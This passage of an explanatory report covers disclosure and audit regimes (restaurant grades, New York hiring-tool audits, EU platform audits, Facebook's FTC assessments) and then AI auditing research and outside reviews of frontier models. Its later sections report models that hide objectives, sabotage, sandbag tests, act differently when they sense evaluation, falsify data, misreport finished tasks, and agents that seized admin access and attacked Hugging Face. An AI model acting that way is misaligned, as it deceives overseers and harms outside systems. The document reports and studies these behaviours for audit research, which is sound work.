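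The last finding probably became the best-known evidence that publishing inspection results improves conduct. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the adoption debates it identified.

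Ho and colleagues were planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle to build on Jin and Leslie's result. When they obtained more data on Los Angeles, they concluded that the result didn't hold up. Jin and Leslie had used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended these to 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are much more numerous. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year but 1,701 confirmed cases.

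The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Cases peaked in 1994 and 1995 and then fell, as egg producers introduced stricter controls. Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made its recovery look like an effect of the grades.

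Neighbouring Orange County also had the outbreak but never introduced grades. Between 1997 and 1998, confirmed salmonella cases fell about 20 per cent in Los Angeles, from 20.0 to 16.1 per 100,000 people, and about 41 per cent in Orange County, from 20.3 to 12.0. Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis as if the other Southern Californian counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found effects there about as large as in Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

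In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion but narrowed it. The fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have affected nearby counties. This could happen if a restaurant chain improved all its kitchens because some were in Los Angeles.

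Spillovers probably did not cause most of the decline. They would have to be larger in Orange County than the direct effect in Los Angeles, and they can't explain why cases began to fall before 1998. San Diego and Riverside counties had graded their restaurants for decades, yet they also had the outbreak and recovered from it. An outbreak linked to eggs is a simpler explanation for all of these patterns.

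The grades could still have prevented some illness without anyone being able to tell. A few outbreaks account for most admissions, so the numbers fluctuate widely. The working-paper version by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reports that using a short period of data often produces false positives, while better designs lack the power to detect even a substantial effect.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other two findings, on inspection scores and customers, and these may well be right. But a higher score is weaker evidence of a cleaner kitchen once a grade depends on it, because inspectors may hesitate to take an A away from a restaurant over one point. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found problems in how grading was designed and carried out. In New York, inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

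There is better evidence that customers react when they see a score at the right moment. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and Yelp, a review website, to post hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions fell by 12 per cent at restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent and made restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. The drop in repeat alerts suggests that some restaurants improved their hygiene, although it is based on inspectors' scores, not cases of illness.

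The dispute also weakens an argument for leaving disclosure to companies. Some cities in Los Angeles County made posting the grade compulsory later than others, and Jin and Leslie estimated that illness fell about as much under voluntary posting as under compulsory posting. That would fit the theory that businesses disclose good results without being forced. But Ho and colleagues show that the voluntary estimate mostly reflects changes in 1998 and the compulsory estimate mostly reflects changes in 1999, both after the outbreak. The similarity is therefore weak evidence on whether AI developers need a legal duty to publish audits.

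Claims about published AI audits could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose Illinois publishes its first audit summaries in 2028 and reported incidents at the audited developers fall by 20 per cent the following year. The audits might have caused the fall, or there might have been an unusual wave of attacks in 2027, followed by better defences across the industry. To tell the difference, researchers would need several years of earlier data, incident counts that don't come from the auditors, and a comparison with developers that faced the same attacks but no audit. A good comparison group may be hard to find because the Illinois audits will cover only the largest developers. Researchers should start collecting the data before the audits begin.

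## Audits of algorithms and online platforms already required

Other governments already require audits of algorithms, as Illinois will. New York City has required them for some hiring software since 2023, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. In the US, a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to pay for outside assessments of its privacy controls. The fourth case, an audit of face-analysis software, was not required, but it is a useful comparison because researchers measured what the companies did afterward.

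### Hiring software in New York City

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates, if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law could therefore cover a language model that ranks CVs.

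The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of the group's applicants that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men (40 per cent) and 240 of 800 women (30 per cent), the ratio for women is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

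Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The tool in the example would have to pass 16 more women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it. The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool finds good employees, since one that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.

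Employers must post a summary of the latest audit on their website, including the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios, and must tell candidates that they use the tool. The rules are much vaguer about how to do the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

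### Why a missing audit proves so little

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits in late 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

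Nobody can tell how many of the 391 employers had to comply with the law, so the 95 per cent that published no audit may not have broken it. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be withholding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". If 40 of the employers used a tool covered by the law, 18 audits would mean that 45 per cent published one. If 300 did, the figure would be 6 per cent. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

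In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. That reasoning fails here because job seekers can't tell whether a silent employer has anything to disclose. An employer can also avoid the law's requirements without changing its software, by saying that managers give the score less weight.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, if not most, fall short of that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Withholding a poor result could make legal sense. The city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while a published ratio of 0.7 could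 become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

The reports were also of little use to the people they were meant for. Students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages, often without finding anything, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, so they omitted a fifth of all ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, so the law probably had some effect, but it is unknown whether it reduced discrimination.

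### Enforcement by complaint

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new money to enforce the law, and had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

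The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. But DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Applicants also rarely know that software rejected them, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

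The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

Enforcement may now be getting stricter. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised, where appropriate, to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. This could show which silent employers the law covers. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division and an aggressive new commissioner, Sam Levine. In October, *The Chief*, a newspaper for the city's public employees, reported that Levine's strategy for AI relies on enforcing existing laws. Employers may still judge for themselves whether the law covers them.

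### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Article 37 requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The company chooses its auditor, but the article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars auditors with conflicts of interest. For example, an auditor must not have recently sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit, and its fee must not depend on the result.

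The auditor grades the platform's compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" and gives an overall grade, but may decline to reach a conclusion if the evidence is insufficient. When a grade isn't "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't. The platform then publishes the audit report and its response. It may remove confidential or security-sensitive details from the public versions, but regulators receive the full ones.

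The first reports came out in late 2024. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 services, though failing a single obligation out of dozens can be enough for a negative overall grade. The grades for individual obligations are more informative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 11 per cent of these were negative in the first round and 6 per cent in the second, while the positive share rose from 72 to 79 per cent.

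KPMG presents this as steady improvement, but it belongs to a network that audits TikTok and has an interest in showing that the audits work. Some services were also new in the second round. Since the three grades add up to 100 per cent, the figures seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose a platform fails 10 of 100 obligations, and the next year its auditor declines to judge five of those ten. The share of negative grades falls from 10 per cent to about 5, even though the platform hasn't changed.

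### What the platform auditors left out

Such gaps were common. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion for Facebook, including those on assessing risks to society and protecting minors. EY explained that the European Commission was investigating Facebook and might find contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this and argues that obligations under investigation need auditing most. FTI Consulting, X's auditor, did assess how X handled risks to society during an investigation, and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust assessments.

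Holznagel also criticizes the audit criteria. The Act requires platforms to do some things "promptly" and to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content. EY copied the legal text into its report as the criterion, added Facebook's own definition where there was one, and agreed in its contract not to interpret the law. An auditor who does this can only check whether the platform follows its own reading of the law. The Act also requires a version of the feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version didn't stay switched on, but EY's report did not mention the problem.

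EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. This exclusion matters because recommendation algorithms determine what most users see. KPMG found no negative grades on recommender systems in the second round. That may reflect better disclosure by the platforms, but it can't show that the algorithms are safe.

The European Commission had introduced standard templates for the audits and, as quoted by EU Reporter, expected them to make reports comparable. Templates can standardise a report's layout, but not the auditor's judgement. In the second round, X received no negative grade on any single obligation, but its overall grade was negative because of the Commission's investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall grade for the same reason. Wikipedia went from having no negative grades to having the largest share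 of negative grades of any service. A change in the auditor's standards seems at least as likely an explanation as a collapse in compliance within a year.

The reports contain new facts. For example, Facebook defines a "timely" response to complaints as 72 hours, and it restricts a user for 24 hours after seven violations in a year. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* calls the first round the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the platforms so far. Auditors also failed platforms on specific duties. In the second round, 43 per cent of reports gave a negative grade on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they had reported, and how to appeal.

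Regulators have acted against platforms, but there is little sign that the audits prompted this action. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information by the Commission and 15 investigations. Two of the investigations had ended in binding commitments and one in a fine of €120 million, imposed on X in December 2025. The Commission had opened the case against X two years earlier, before any audit report existed. Solarova and Pecher (2026) note that little is known about how well the audits ensure compliance.

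The Commission publishes a list of the services that must have an audit, and this part of the design works better than New York's. The list let KPMG see that two of the services, Temu and XNXX, had published no report by December 2025.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of misleading users about their privacy. The settlement, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval.

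In 2013 and 2014, a personality quiz on Facebook collected data from up to 87 million people, including the roughly 270,000 who installed it and their friends. Its developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015. PwC nevertheless concluded in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance. The affair became a scandal in March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee spoke to journalists.

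PwC had judged Facebook against criteria specific to the company, starting from management's own statements about its controls. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray argued that this made such assessments much weaker than audits. A control that made app developers agree to Facebook's rules could work as described even if a developer sold the data. The public version of PwC's report was heavily redacted, so outsiders couldn't tell what the firm had tested or whether Facebook had told it about the quiz.

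In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and rewrote the order. The assessor must now gather facts and run tests independently rather than rely mainly on management's statements, and the FTC can remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions, which the company opposed, and cited the assessor's finding of several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The new rules may have made the assessor stricter, although any assessor would have been more careful after such a scandal.

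### Naming companies in public

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender-classification software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers told the companies about the results and then named the companies publicly.

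*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
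| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The large, rapid improvements suggest that publicity worked, but five companies are too few to rule out other explanations, and there are no earlier scores to show whether Amazon and Kairos were improving too. The three companies named in the first audit also knew which kind of test to prepare for, so their products may have improved less on ordinary photographs. Even so, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, could have read it too, and their products still made many of the errors it described.

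Amazon disputed the results, arguing that the researchers had tested an outdated version and had confused guessing gender with identifying people. Diakopoulos observes that companies have less room to contest an audit whose methods are hard to fault, which is a good reason for auditors to publish their methods. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to US police. In 2022 Microsoft began withdrawing its gender-guessing feature. The audits gave campaigners evidence, but the protests probably had more influence on the timing.

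### The four cases compared

| | New York hiring tools | EU platforms | Facebook, 2012 order | Face analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Data on applicants; seldom the vendor's code | Broad legal right to data, not always used | Documents and staff; heavy reliance on management | Public product only |
| Who chose the auditor | Employer | Platform | Facebook, with FTC approval | The researchers themselves |
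| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | Report and the platform's response, with redactions | Not required; redacted versions came out later | Full results and company names |
| Consequence | Small fines, rarely a threat so far | Written response; possible fines from the Commission | Clean assessments, then a $5 billion fine after journalists exposed the problem | Bad publicity; lower error rates within months |

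The face-analysis audit had the least access and the clearest results. Its method worked because anyone with the right photographs could measure the errors from outside. The same method would not have uncovered what the quiz's developer did with Facebook users' data. An auditor could find that only with access to internal records and a reason to look beyond the company's own account.

In all three compulsory schemes, the audited companies chose their auditor and also controlled another important part of the process. New York prescribes an exact formula but lets employers decide whether it applies to them. The EU decides which platforms need an audit, but auditors let the platforms define many of the criteria. PwC assessed Facebook against Facebook's own description of its controls. Illinois has avoided New York's mistake by using a revenue threshold, which will let outsiders identify most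 developers that should have published an audit summary but haven't.

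## Controlled tests of audit methods on AI models

When an auditor passes a real product, nobody has a full list of its faults to check the result against. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model and asking an auditor to find it. They can also vary the auditor's access, time or tools and see how this affects what the auditor finds.

### The argument over access

Much of the early debate about access was theoretical. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors with only black-box access must guess which of a vast number of inputs to try, so they will often miss unusual failures. With white-box access, they can use the model's internal values to search for failures, or fine-tune the model to reveal dormant abilities. The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the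 developer's own test results, which help auditors decide where to look.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, from the same year, called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. It stressed that the outputs show how the system would behave in practice and that the same test works on models of any design. These positions are compatible, but neither establishes when deeper access is worth the added security risk.

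In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock and colleagues, proposed three access levels, which describe what an evaluator receives. Assurance levels are a separate measure of how far to trust the conclusion.

- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update.
- **AL2** combines grey-box access with substantial information, such as the methods and sample sizes of the developer's own tests. It might suit a model with much greater abilities than the last one.
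- **AL3** combines white-box access with comprehensive information, including full internal reports. It might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

The time evaluators get with a model also matters. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues expect more access and time to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. This is plausible, but they based their access levels on earlier literature and expert discussions, not on an experiment comparing the levels.

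### Access, queries and computing power together

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used a probe, a small neural network trained for each task, as the auditor. Their experiments jointly varied the number of queries the probe could use, its size (their measure of computing power) and its access to the model's hidden layers. These layers are the stages in which a model computes its answer, and the researchers revealed them one at a time, starting nearest the output.

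They set the probe three tasks:

- **Fairness gaps.** Estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people.
- **Substituted answers.** Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent.
- **Lies.** Decide whether a language model's reply is a lie.

The measure of success for substituted answers and lies was AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

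| Task | Models audited | Effect of more queries | Effect of more access | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gaps | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, with larger probes | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
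| Lies | Four language models | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | One hidden layer adds 0.13; each further one adds 0.01 or less | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 |

Additional queries matter most when measuring fairness gaps, because a fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. Auditors of hiring software in New York compare selection rates, so they would probably gain more from data on additional applicants than from the model's weights.

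A probe that saw only the model's yes-or-no output stayed at 0.50 on substituted answers, however many queries it had, because a bare "yes" contains no sign of which input produced it. An auditor of a public product might get around this by sending the same inputs from an ordinary customer's account, but that isn't possible before release.

In detecting lies, a probe given 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer, it reached 0.98. The value of access also depended on the model. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access based on one model could be wrong for another.

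The high scores apply only to the kind of lie the probes were trained on, in which someone had instructed the model to deceive. Goyal and colleagues also tried the probes on unfamiliar lies, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. On these, the average AUROC with the most transcripts and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes on two of the models scored slightly below 0.5. More training examples generally lowered the scores on unfamiliar lies, probably because the probes learned details specific to instructed lies. An auditor looking for deception in a new frontier model won't know what form it takes, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well a probe would detect it.

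The classifiers in the other two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and their results may not hold for a chatbot. Some charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than a single attempt would. A better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources, though. The results suggest that a developer unwilling to share everything could sometimes offer one hidden layer or many more queries instead, but they don't establish a general minimum for access.

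### Searching for a hidden fault

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a fault and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In the best-known game, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, the model had a hidden objective of getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were graded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found this objective; the team that failed had only black-box access.

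That result fits the case for deeper access, but even if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams had to fail, the team with less access had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The successful teams could also search the model's training data, which outside auditors may not receive even when they can see the weights.

Unlike people, AI auditors can replay a game without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, a single AI agent solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to success. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on a new one.

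Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 per cent with the best black-box tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. White-box tools did worse overall, though they helped with some faults. One of them raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16.

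This result seems to contradict the earlier game, possibly because the agent often used its tools badly or followed false leads. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model or a human specialist might have learned more from the same access. Its average success rate ranged from 22 to 51 per cent depending on how the researchers had trained the models it audited, so an auditor's catch rate on one set of planted faults may be a poor guide to its catch rate on others.

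Human judgement made a large difference in a smaller game at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the company's pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage its work and two harmless ones. A researcher working with an AI agent sorted all five correctly within two hours. Coin flips would do this one time in 32. In its own report, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid them. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An audit report that gave only average scores could also hide such evidence from readers.

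Those saboteurs did not try to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which some models concealed their abilities during tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of five models correctly and had wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing. One team and five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and faults that arise by accident may be easier to find. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a low score on a dangerous-ability test as proof that the ability is absent.

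### False alarms

An auditor can find every planted fault by reporting everything that looks odd, but this also produces false alarms. Liu and Yang (2026) measured both faults found and false alarms in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained 32 models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and planted one flaw in each of 24. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times through queries alone.

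It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But it made about 11 checkable reports of problems per run, and 60 per cent of these failed the check Liu and Yang specified in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count. Of all checkable reports, 15 per cent described problems the researchers could not find in the model. A simple script, written by people who knew the three kinds of flaw, found all 24 flaws. These models had only 25 inputs, so a chatbot would be much harder to audit this way.

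False alarms can be even more common with language models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from an unmodified Llama model. With one style of questioning, it correctly concluded in only 8 per cent of trials that the model had no hidden quirk. With two others, it did so about half the time. When it was wrong, it typically reported a vague goal of maximising user engagement, which could plausibly be attributed to most models.

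Suppose, as before, that 200 of every 1,000 models have a serious defect. An auditor that flagged all of these and 92 per cent of the sound ones would flag 936 models. Only 21 per cent of the flagged models would be defective, compared with 20 per cent of all models, so a developer would learn almost nothing from a flag. Human auditors can reduce false alarms by checking each suspicion with new tests, but a one-week evaluation may not leave enough time for this.

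### Models that respond to who is asking

Audit results can also mislead if a model behaves differently for an auditor than for an ordinary user. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rate in tests was partly due to its awareness of being tested.

*User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published with the nonprofit Transluce in August 2026, gave Claude models the same tasks while changing only the user's apparent identity. The 280 identities included well-known AI researchers, celebrities and invented members of the public. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. It was also 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems, and graded answers 0.11 points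 lower out of ten.

These averages are small, but some individuals had a larger effect. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's reported confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users. Invented people with jobs at AI organisations had a similar but weaker effect on Claude, so an auditor's work email address might change some results.

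Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less useful for detecting this effect. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30 per cent of its reasoning traces, while the newest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent. Zhong and colleagues mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they graded answers, not whether they did anything dangerous. Their results don't show that any audit reached the wrong conclusion. Auditors could easily check for the effect by repeating some of their tests under ordinary names.

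Experts disagree about how much sampling real use would help. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was unconvinced because random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling real use seems well suited to checking a claim such as 95 per cent accuracy, but it can't show what a model would do with a tool it hasn't yet been given.

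Auditors can also make their tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an AI auditor the instructions, tools and code that a model would encounter in real work. The tests became harder to distinguish from real use, with the score on the paper's realism measure rising from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate at which models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly. The less realistic tests had apparently missed little of this cheating, but they may miss more of other faults.

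### Do repeated evaluations agree?

Repeating an evaluation with the same model, questions and apparent user may give a different result. *EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, ran the same conversation with Claude Opus 4.7 five times. The model's score for directing a user in crisis to help ranged from 2 to 10, with a standard deviation of 3. An average of five runs would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and an auditor would need 36 runs to reduce that to half a point.

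Overall averages vary less. *AlphaEval* (2026) tested one AI agent three times on a range of professional tasks and reported an overall margin of 1.83 points. But its "95 per cent" intervals for individual fields extend only one standard deviation either side of the mean. By the usual formula for three runs, the margin for procurement and operations would be about 12 points instead of 4.7.

Some of the variation could come from the AI models that often grade the answers. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), regrading identical answers three times changed the scores very little, which suggests that a grader can score the same answer consistently. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that six AI graders gave inconsistent verdicts when researchers translated an answer or reworded it without changing its meaning. A grader can also be consistently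 wrong, so auditors still need people to check a sample of its verdicts.

This variation makes auditors' work harder to recheck. If an auditor reports a crisis score of 9 and a second team gets 3 from a single run, both may have done the test properly. The overseer would need many runs from each before accusing either of a mistake.

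## Outside reviews of frontier AI models so far

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all let outsiders examine their most capable models. They did so mostly by choice, so these reviews show what auditors get to see and publish when the developer sets the terms.

### Tests shortly before release

In the most common kind of review, a developer gives an evaluator a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks before releasing it. The developer chooses the evaluator, the access and the deadline.

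Access has improved since 2024. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model that year, it couldn't read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. It asked o1 for summaries of its reasoning instead, and OpenAI cautioned that these might not be faithful. By August 2025, METR could have an AI system review GPT-5's actual reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything had made the results misleading. Such answers are weaker evidence than a test, but they commit the developer to claims that someone can check later.

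Some outside reviews have found models behaving deceptively. Apollo Research reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to finish tasks and denied its earlier actions, but that it probably couldn't cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo also found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had deliberately underperformed in tests. Evaluators can report such behaviour but cannot delay a release.

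The main objection to these tests is that they come too late. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, because companies run them internally. Events in 2026 supported this. On 26 June, the day METR published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test gained administrator access to one of the company's research systems. In July, agents from another run of that test attacked Hugging Face.

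Only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, in a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

### Six days at OpenAI

Soon after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI agreed to an investigation on 29 July, and the results appeared on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

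The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records the investigators saw were from 7 July or later.

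The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. A regulator would probably want to examine several of these first.

The investigators couldn't send prompts to the main model, and OpenAI said it had also removed its own researchers' access. The investigators could read the agents' actions and reasoning, but they couldn't run the same task with different instructions to test what had caused the agents' behavior.

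### Finding out what was missing

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and later had about 200 more. To check how complete this set was, they picked 100 random messages from a message board the agents had used and tried to trace each to its author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those.

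OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the set of transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. It then supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and identified the probable source of six more. Financial auditors use a similar test when they trace a sample of delivery notes to the accounts to check for unrecorded sales.

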